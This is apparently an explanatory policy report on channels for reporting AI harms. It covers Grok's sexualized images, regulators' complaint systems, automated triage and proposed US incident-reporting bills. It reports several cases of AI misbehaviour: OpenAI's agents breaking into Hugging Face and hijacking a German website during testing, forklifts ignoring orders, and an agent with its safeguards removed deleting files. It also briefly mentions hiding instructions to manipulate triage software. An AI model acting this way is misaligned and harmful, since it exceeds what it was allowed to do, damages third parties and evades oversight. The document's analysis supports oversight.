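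On January 9, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying users. British officials derided the change for turning an unlawful service into a premium one. On January 14, X said nobody would be able to use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

It is impossible to say which government caused the second change, because by then two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation, and the British government was openly discussing a ban. Blocking was the only measure that stopped access without X's cooperation, and Malaysia used it after deciding that X was relying too much on users to report abuse. But people could get around the blocks with a VPN, and governments can use the same power to block a newspaper within a day.

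The January restrictions did not solve the problem. In February, Reuters published tests in which its reporters told Grok that the people in their photos didn't consent to being sexualized. Grok still made sexualized images in 45 of the first 55 attempts. The Ofcom, Commission and California investigations were still open at the end of that month. Legislators made more lasting changes, using the case to justify the EU's ban on such systems and the British power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

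### Why was the response to OpenAI slower?

California is the best comparison because the same attorney general, Rob Bonta, dealt with both cases. He told xAI to stop about two weeks after the Grok images became a major story, but took almost four months to sue OpenAI, even though he had a head start. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays Politico's report that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and that he had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 that included security commitments.

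One reason is that the law was clearer in Grok's case. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and many places also ban sexual fakes of adults made without their consent. No law plainly bans losing control of a model during a test, so California had to build a case from general rules on business practices and nuisance. The other reason is that anyone could look at Grok's replies and count them, but only OpenAI had the records of its tests.

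The Grok case was also more urgent, because Grok was still making images while officials debated what to do. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20 and stopped training the main model involved on July 25, a month before Alabama's subpoena. No government forced it to make those changes. A subpoena could still obtain an account of what OpenAI knew beforehand, and a court order could stop it from quietly dropping its new safeguards later.

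Both cases depended on publicity. Without press coverage, Grok's victims would have been left mostly with X's complaint form, whereas Hugging Face could detect the attack, call law enforcement and publish its own account. A smaller victim might not have been able to do any of this. Mission Local notes that Reuters later uncovered a May incident in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 didn't require a report of it either.

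## Can these bodies handle the reports they receive?

Most reports from outsiders never make the news, so what happens to them depends on ordinary staff and procedures. New York City received two complaints about AI hiring tools in about two years, and auditors found it was overlooking most of the problems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and believes many were bogus.

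### Two complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which covers software that screens or scores job applicants. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the audit and tell applicants about the software.

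The New York State Comptroller's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings that December. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, these included three direct tests of how well enforcement worked:

- *Complaints.* The department had received two.
- *Phone calls.* Auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general information line, about hiring tools. N'dure puts the share that went wrong at 75%, or nine calls.
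- *Company checks.* The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

Twelve calls is a small sample, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be terrible for a phone line that many New Yorkers would try first.

But lost calls can't explain why there were so few complaints. Even if three-quarters of all complaints were lost, the two that arrived would mean people had tried to file only about eight, in a city of more than eight million. A better explanation, from the Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), is that applicants often don't know AI screened them. So an employer that illegally hides its tool is less likely to attract a complaint than one that obeys the law and posts a notice.

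The company checks are the most worrying result because the department didn't need complaints to do them. Its staff looked at the right companies and still missed nearly everything the auditors found. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, so people who complain now may fare better.

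### How the CFPB handles millions of complaints

The CFPB takes complaints about financial products. A customer could report a bank's chatbot for giving false information about a loan, but the woman worried about her brother couldn't use it. Its process is still worth knowing, because few government bodies get so many companies to answer so many people. It works like this:

1. The consumer describes the problem and names the company.
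2. The CFPB decides where the complaint should go. In 2025 it sent 90% to companies, referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% not actionable.
3. The company has 15 calendar days to respond. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation and then a final response within 60 days.
4. The company replies in writing to both the consumer and the CFPB, and reports whether it paid money, fixed the problem in some other way or only explained itself.

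The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that in 2025 the bureau passed on 97% of these complaints within a day, and companies answered 99.6% of them on time. Companies paid money in less than 1% of cases, gave some other relief in 37% and gave only an explanation in 53%.

The CFPB can move this fast because the companies do most of the complaint handling. This suits a dispute between one customer and one bank, but it is much less suitable for a danger to other people, because a company can satisfy the customer who complained without changing anything for everyone else.

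Companies also do some of the triage and have an interest in the result. They returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. It may have received more fake complaints than its competitors, but a regulator would want to check.

### Did AI cause a fivefold rise in complaints?

Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the CFPB had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI to write them. The official figures show a huge rise but don't support that explanation.

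The CFPB received about 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, a fourfold increase in two years. From January to September 2026 it sent companies almost 5.4 million, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report described in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026). At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 7.2 million, which is 20% more than the 5.98 million the CFPB says it sent in 2025, or about 33% more than the 5.4 million Bracken gives for that year. The lower 2025 figure may leave out complaints that companies returned without a substantive answer. A fivefold rise is therefore possible only if the count starts several years earlier.

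AI probably contributed, but there are good reasons to doubt that it was the main cause:

- Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.
- In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit reports or similar consumer reports. The CFPB mainly blames credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad debts off their records, and social media personalities who give financial advice. It says AI makes the problem worse.
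- American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* points to a scam that went viral on TikTok.
- Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* found that 59.3% of the complaint texts published from 2025 matched another one word for word. A language model usually words each complaint a little differently, so identical texts suggest that people were copying templates.

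Chen credits the claim to research by Chris Schmitz, but Schmitz's paper on the subject is much more cautious. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources had linked a surge in demand to AI. They write that their method can't show whether AI caused any of the surges or how much it added to them. In nearly all the cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

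The GAO couldn't verify the CFPB's concerns about abuse of its system either. The CFPB had declined to answer routine questions about its data and referred the auditors to public information. The auditors concluded that the data were reliable enough to show trends in the number and types of complaints.

### The CFPB made complaining harder

In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings telling people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed it with the credit bureau. NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that the warnings also make people agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements" about whether they are eligible for help. Orrick (2026) reports that in June the CFPB announced a two-step login and questions about third parties who file for someone else, and said it planned to check addresses. In August the CFPB said it would stop publishing the text of complaints.

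Some of this is reasonable, since fake complaints waste time that staff could spend on real ones. But a credit repair firm that routinely files complaints can learn to get through a two-step login, while a confused or frightened person may give up. Schmitz and colleagues note that obstacles like these are quick to introduce and usually work, but mostly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or bad with computers. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that governments may start rationing access without thinking it through.

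Ending publication will make it harder for researchers to spot new kinds of harm, such as a lender's chatbot that misleads people about their payments. Frank on Fraud could find the copied complaints only because the CFPB had published their text.

### How many people are there to read reports?

The available figures come from different years and count different things, but they give a sense of the scale:

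| Body | Reports | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | 6.6 million in 2025 | About 1,000 in mid-2026, down from about 1,700 at the start of 2025 |
| FTC | 3 million about fraud and scams in 2025 | About 1,100, the level its chairman told Congress in 2025 he was aiming for |
| NHTSA's defects office | About 78,000 in 2014 | One person for the first screening |
| New York's AI office (DIGIT) | None from the public until January 2027 | First full-time hire announced in September 2026 |

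The CFPB lost nearly 40% of its workforce between January 2025 and July 2026 and has proposed cutting the remaining staff by 67%, according to Bracken. Together, the cuts would leave about a fifth of the staff it had at the start of 2025. Its complaint team would shrink less, with a proposed cut of 40% from its early-2025 level, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

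The CPSC, which isn't in the table, began 2025 with roughly 500 employees to cover about 15,000 types of product. Because it has to forward and publish complete reports, a surge in reports would take up staff time whether or not they were any good.

Americans for Financial Reform's *The Rise of Fraud Scams and Abuse Targeting Vulnerable Americans* (2026) gives a figure of 3 million reports for the FTC. Many of the agency's employees review mergers or do administrative work. If 300 of them investigate consumer cases, each would have 10,000 reports a year, or 40 every working day, which is more than anyone could investigate.

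This calculation leaves out a lot. Thousands of reports may describe the same scam, and one case can deal with all of them. The FTC also shares the work with contractors and other agencies. On the other hand, the 3 million figure excludes some kinds of complaints the FTC receives, and a case about a chatbot may take far longer than one about a fake lottery.

It also doesn't show how many reports concern AI. The 200 ChatGPT complaints that WIRED obtained average about six a month. One employee could read a month's complaints in a morning. Even with its current staff, the FTC could therefore have someone read every complaint about a major chatbot if it had a reliable way to identify them.

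### What makes a report easy to sort?

Few forms ask for everything that an investigator needs, but people can put it in the description anyway. A useful report includes:

- *The product and version.* This determines which body has jurisdiction. The father can copy the toy's brand and model number from the box and the version number from its app, if it has one. Someone using a chatbot should give the model's name, if they can see it, and say whether they used the developer's own app or another company's product.
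- *The date and time.* Companies often change their models without telling users. A date helps the developer find the right version and the right logs, and helps an agency link the report to others from the same week.
- *The exact output.* The sender should copy the AI's words, along with what came before them. The talking bear Kumma failed only after a long conversation, so its last answer alone would have been misleading.
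- *Whether it happens again.* "Four times out of ten" is much better than "often". If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a hundred, an official who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it. The father shouldn't hand the toy back to his daughter to find out, though.
- *The harm.* The report should say who got hurt and how badly, or what could easily have happened, and whether the danger is continuing.
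- *The evidence.* Screenshots, exported conversations and medical records are all useful, and the sender should keep unedited copies. If a form doesn't take attachments, the sender can say what they have.

An official can't do much if the sister writes, "This chatbot is making my brother crazy and somebody needs to do something." She could instead write: "On November 3 the chatbot told my brother that strangers really were watching him through the walls. He stopped taking his medication that week and still talks to it every day. I have the full conversations." If she also named the chatbot, her report would tell an official what happened, how urgent it is and what to ask her for.

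A longer report isn't necessarily better. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of their 84 cases, and some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. People can use a chatbot to help write a report, but they should cut anything it adds that they didn't see themselves.

AI has also made good writing a weaker sign that a complaint is genuine. A careful, well-organized complaint used to take some effort, but now anyone can produce a hundred in an afternoon. Details that an official can check, such as a serial number or a link to the original conversation, therefore matter more.

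### Should software sort the reports?

An agency with more reports than its staff can handle will want software to sort them. In 21 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments have already introduced AI tools to deal with the surge, mostly for a single step in the process.

There is a strong case for using software to sort reports. Software can read every report on the day it arrives, in any language, and detect that 40 people in 12 states have described the same dangerous answer. Human sorting can also be very poor. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one NHTSA employee did the first screening of all complaints from car owners, about 330 a day, and set aside roughly nine out of ten.

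Experienced people miss serious patterns too. In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating air bags that had failed to inflate in certain General Motors cars, but colleagues saw no clear trend and declined. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014 for a faulty ignition switch that could disable the air bags, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The main argument against automated sorting is that it may discard the rare reports that matter most. Software trained on past cases picks out reports that resemble them. Wang et al. (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, built a model that predicts which CFPB complaints will win money, using inputs such as the complaint's text and the company's identity. That could be useful to a bank or a regulator, but it would be a bad way to rank warnings about AI, because a new kind of harm has no past cases to resemble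 and a small startup's name would give the model no useful information.

When software screens reports, its mistakes are hard to find. Suppose an agency gets 100,000 reports, of which 50 are serious, and its software catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff now have to read only 2,044 reports, but the software has discarded five serious ones among nearly 98,000 others. If staff checked 1,000 of the discarded reports at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five, and they might well conclude that the software had missed nothing serious.

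A report like the sister's could get lost. Nobody has attacked her brother and he hasn't been to a hospital, so a filter that screens for injuries might rank her report below one about a burned finger.

People may also try to manipulate the software, for example by hiding instructions for it in a complaint. If an agency uses a chatbot company's model to sort complaints about chatbots, it should check that the model treats complaints about that company the same way as complaints about others.

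These risks justify limiting what the software can do, but not going back to one person reading 330 complaints a day. Software could group duplicates, suggest where each report belongs and put the urgent ones first, without closing any. A person should read every report that describes a death, an injury, a child in danger or an ongoing threat. Some people would exaggerate to get a person's attention, but an official can usually dismiss a weak claim quickly. The agency should also keep low-ranked reports and search them again whenever a similar one arrives, because a complaint that looked trivial may turn out to be the first of many.

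An agency can measure what the software misses by doing roughly what the Comptroller's auditors did when they called 311. It could write 50 realistic reports of serious harm, mix them in with the real ones and count how many reach a person. If about five failed to reach anyone, the software would probably be discarding a tenth of the serious reports, at least of the kinds the agency tested.

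## Which dangers have no clear recipient, and what would fix that?

Each of the four sample reports has a possible recipient, but most of the recipients can ignore the report or can't fix the problem. Coverage is weakest for five kinds of danger: behavior that hasn't hurt anyone yet, software that is neither a physical product nor a medical device, a flaw that several companies share, downloadable models with no responsible operator, and systems whose developers are based abroad. Researchers have proposed national reporting systems since at least 2024. Congress hasn't created one, and the leading AI bills of late 2026 deal mainly with reports from developers.

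### Where should each sample report go?

| Report | Best recipient | Second choice | Legal hook | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, US | State attorney general | FTC | Bans on unfair and deceptive practices | Neither has to investigate, and the company may deny that the chatbot caused the harm |
| Chatbot, EU | AI Office, or the national authority for a smaller company's app | Data-protection authority, if the brother takes part | The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people | The sister has to allege exploitation, and nobody owes her a decision under the AI Act |
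| Toy, US | CPSC | State attorney general | The law behind SaferProducts.gov | The CPSC may decide that a conversation isn't a risk of injury |
| Toy, EU | National product-safety authority | Data-protection authority, if the toy records children | Toy-safety and product-safety law | The authority may put toys that have hurt someone first |
| Shared flaw, US | CERT/CC | CISA | None, unless a company lied about its safeguards | Neither can make the four companies fix it |
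| Shared flaw, EU | A member of the AI Office's scientific panel | A company that builds on one of the models | Duties to reduce systemic risk | The panel can ignore the researcher, and the company may not want to upset its supplier |
| Agent, US | FBI, through IC3 | CISA | Computer-crime law | Perhaps no person intended the break-in |
| Agent, EU | National police | Data-protection authority | Computer-crime and data-protection law | The trail may lead to another country or to nobody |

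Some of these rankings are close. The CPSC comes first for the father because it is the only US agency that might have to send his report to the manufacturer, but a state attorney general is more likely to care what the toy said. CERT/CC, the researcher's best recipient in the US, isn't part of the government.

### Doesn't existing law already cover these dangers?

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that agencies such as the FDA, the FTC and NHTSA already have recall or enforcement powers that apply to unsafe or deceptive AI products. They argue that in many cases regulators may have the tools they need and lack only good information about where the risks arise. This is a serious objection to creating new regulators, but it is stronger for some of the five gaps than for others.

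It works best for chatbots and other pure software. Consumer-protection law applies to a service even if it isn't a physical product, as the states suing OpenAI have argued. The EU's new product-liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognized psychological harm. So the brother may have a legal claim. But a lawsuit might take three years to compensate him, and he needs someone to test the chatbot now. No US safety regulator has to look at his sister's report, whereas the CPSC has to process a complete report about a toaster.

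The law only partly covers dangerous AI behavior that hasn't injured anyone. The FTC can act against a practice that is likely to cause injury, and criminal law punishes some attempts and some reckless conduct. But a personal-injury claim normally requires an injury, so the father can't sue if his daughter never lit the match. Waiting for an injury also misses most warnings. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, so nobody can check whether AI follows the same pattern.

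Existing law does very little about a flaw shared by several companies' models. An agency could investigate each of the four companies separately, but no US or EU body has to check whether a flaw in one company's model also exists in the others. If the researcher told only one company and it fixed the problem within a week, it would generally have no duty to warn its three competitors. Its lawyers might also worry that discussing safety measures with them could violate antitrust law.

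It is harder to find a recipient for reports about downloadable models. The criminal law covers people who deliberately use one to commit a crime. But suppose a hobbyist removes a model's safeguards, posts the altered copy under a nickname and disappears. A small firm then builds an agent on that copy, and the agent deletes files belonging to the firm's customers. The customers can sue the firm, but it may have no money. The original developer will say that somebody else changed the model, and the EU's directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. No authority can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The most useful recipient of a report may be the website that hosts the altered model, which can at least take it down and post a warning.

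Enforcement is the main problem when developers are based abroad. The FTC Act covers foreign conduct that is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, and European authorities can act against a company with no EU office, as Italy did with DeepSeek. A foreign toymaker usually sells through an importer, which the CPSC can order to act. But a foreign chatbot company may have no staff or bank account in the country where the harm happens, so officials may have to ask app stores to remove its product or internet providers to block it.

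Better information would help with all five gaps, as Gailmard and colleagues suggest, but it wouldn't give anyone a duty to compare companies or a way to reach a developer who can't be found.

### How aviation persuaded pilots to report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way for the warning to reach TWA's. The flaw the researcher found creates much the same risk, because one company can learn of a danger while its competitors remain exposed to it.

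The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. The version that NASA runs, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, works roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what went wrong, including any mistake of their own.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the sender for details. They then remove the identifying information and send back a dated receipt.
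3. The analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add the anonymized report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. The pilot must have reported within 10 days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had a clean record for the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

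This system made it safer for pilots to report their mistakes than to keep quiet, which had usually been the safest choice before. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. They also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in designing it.

Other industries have found it hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part. Some later left because they thought the program was ineffective, so a trusted recipient is evidently not enough if people see no results.

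The same bargain may also well not work for AI. Pilots confess to NASA in exchange for protection from punishment. The sister has nothing to confess, so immunity would not help her, and she mainly wants someone to respond. The researcher would value protection more, because a company might sue or close the researcher's accounts.

AI developers, unlike outsiders, may have many problems of their own to report. But they compete fiercely, and they may fear bad publicity or a private lawsuit more than a regulator's fine. Wei and Heim add that developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. If AI companies and their regulator become too close, the regulator could also start to serve the industry's interests.

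Legal protection might still persuade some people to report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opposing lawyers couldn't obtain the reports, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior. It would make sense to protect reports of near misses and flaws but not of deaths and serious injuries, since even aviation's system doesn't excuse accidents.

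### What became of the 2024 proposals?

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, probably at NIST. Companies, researchers and the public could use it, and senders could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The staff could follow up on credible threats and alert other agencies, but the proposal set no deadline for doing so.

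CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid system the same year. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people and organizations could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to submit reports. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. CSET argued that each kind of reporting has limitations on its own. In health care, for example, voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

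The FDA's experience supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in its MedWatch database. They also describe a study of state laws that made companies report data breaches to attorneys general, which found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10%. But a mandatory system can fail if it defines what must be reported too narrowly. Some of the state laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

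Two relevant bills died in committee when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. One, a Senate bill, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The other, the Secure AI Act, would have expanded the government's databases of software weaknesses to cover AI. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for standards on responding to AI incidents. Gailmard and colleagues welcomed this but noted that it fell short of a full reporting system.

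California and New York have since put part of CSET's idea into law by combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. But both laws cover only a very narrow class of events, and neither set up an independent agency to investigate them.

In December 2025, the Future Society, a nonprofit, revived the idea of a federal system by calling for a national incident database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose to report near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

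### A shared hotline for attorneys general

States could act without waiting for Congress. In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) suggested a single online portal for all 50 states, perhaps run by the National Association of Attorneys General. A small state's lawyers could then see the same reports as New York's, and the sister wouldn't have to rely on her own state having staff who understood chatbots.

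Frazier would also invite people to report good and neutral experiences, so that officials don't rely too heavily on alarming stories. This seems like a mistake, because the people who volunteer their experiences won't be typical, as Frazier accepts, and a survey could measure ordinary use much better. The good and neutral reports would also give staff more to read before they got to the dangerous cases.

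The hotline's other weakness is that no attorney general would have to act on what it collected. The states don't appear to have created it yet.

### Do the new federal bills give the public a channel?

Congress had three major frontier AI proposals in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how the government would find out about a danger:

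- *FRONTIER Act.* Independent organizations would check the developers' work, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- *MONITOR Act.* Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would again do the checking.
- *SAFE AI Act.* Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. This was still a discussion draft.

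The published descriptions of these proposals don't mention a form or phone line for the public. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline includes incident reporting "from frontier labs" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Before introducing the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

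A short clause could add a public channel to any of them, but few people seem to be pushing for one. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal law. They asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further, but not for a way for the public to report dangers.

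The July version of FRONTIER would have covered some near misses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The warehouse manager whose forklifts ignored orders would have witnessed a reportable incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have had 72 hours to report it, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. But the developer might never learn about an incident in someone else's warehouse unless the manager told it. The manager could also tell the state attorney general, who could then check whether the developer had reported the incident.

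That version also covered developers operating in foreign commerce, and it treated releasing a model's weights as a change that could require a new risk assessment. This would help before a release, but afterwards a federal order could only stop the developer from distributing the model, not delete copies already downloaded.

According to PYMNTS, a separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

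None of this would do much for the sister or the father, because the bills are about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The SAFE AI draft might help the logistics company more. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the company might not have to show that a person meant to break in. It would still have to find out which developer's model the agent ran on.

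The bills could also affect the state channels open to the public. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors aimed it at laws like California's. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so those channels should remain.

Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take another 18 months to start.

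### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Who reports | Who receives | What must follow | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal hub | Companies, researchers and the public | Probably NIST | Nothing specific, though staff may investigate and share reports | Congress, an estimated $10–25 million a year |
| Hybrid system | Companies must, and anyone else may | A government agency or another independent body | An independent agency investigates significant incidents | Undecided |
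| Attorneys general's hotline | Consumers | All 50 states | Staff vet and share reports, but nobody has to act | Probably the states |
| Federal frontier regulator | Developers and the people who check their models | A new office in the Commerce Department | Depends on the bill; the regulator could block a model | Congress |

A voluntary hub would suit the researcher best, because one office could warn all four companies. The hotline would help the sister more, because those who receive its reports can sue. Only the hybrid clearly combines mandatory reports from companies with a route for everyone else, which would let investigators compare a company's account of an event with someone else's.

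A federal regulator would have the most power, but it needs staff to use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, according to the title of an essay on the July bill. A June draft would have put CAISI in charge instead, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But Gailmard and colleagues described CAISI in 2025 as underfunded and understaffed, and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had a budget of only $10 million in fiscal 2024.

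### Cost, false reports, trade secrets and duplication

*Cost.* If each employee costs $200,000 a year, including office space and computers, the hub's estimated budget would pay for about 50 to 125 people. The low end of that budget matches the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor, but even the high end is trivial for the federal government. The estimate is rough, and it could be far too low if the hub receives a very large number of complaints. The hub could limit costs by promising everyone a quick first check and investigating only the most serious reports.

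Competitors, pranksters and people with grudges could send in false reports. But staff can often test a claim about a model more easily than a claim about a disputed debt, because they can try the same prompt themselves. A failed test doesn't prove that the sender lied, though. If the hub keeps unconfirmed reports private, a false one does the company less damage.

*Trade secrets and lawsuits.* Companies reasonably worry about disclosing how their models work. Croxton and colleagues would let only government agencies see sensitive specifications. An outsider's report rarely raises this problem. The sister's evidence, for example, is a conversation the company already showed to her brother.

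Lawsuits are a bigger concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reports could open the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that learns from reported incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. She is right about companies that fix the problem, but a company that reports a danger and then does nothing has created evidence against itself. Wei and Heim warn that firms may keep fewer records for this reason. A fair compromise would stop lawyers from using a voluntary near-miss report in court but let an injured person obtain the underlying logs.

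*Duplication.* Thierer also worries that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect useless information. In cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. An AI law could avoid adding to this duplication by letting one report from a developer satisfy several agencies.

A single public form would reduce duplication, but only if filing it had the same legal effect as filing with the right agency. If the father sent his report to a new hub, the CPSC's five-day deadline for forwarding it to the toymaker wouldn't start until the CPSC received it. Congress could fix this by giving the hub its own forwarding deadline and requiring the receiving agency to tell the father what it decided.
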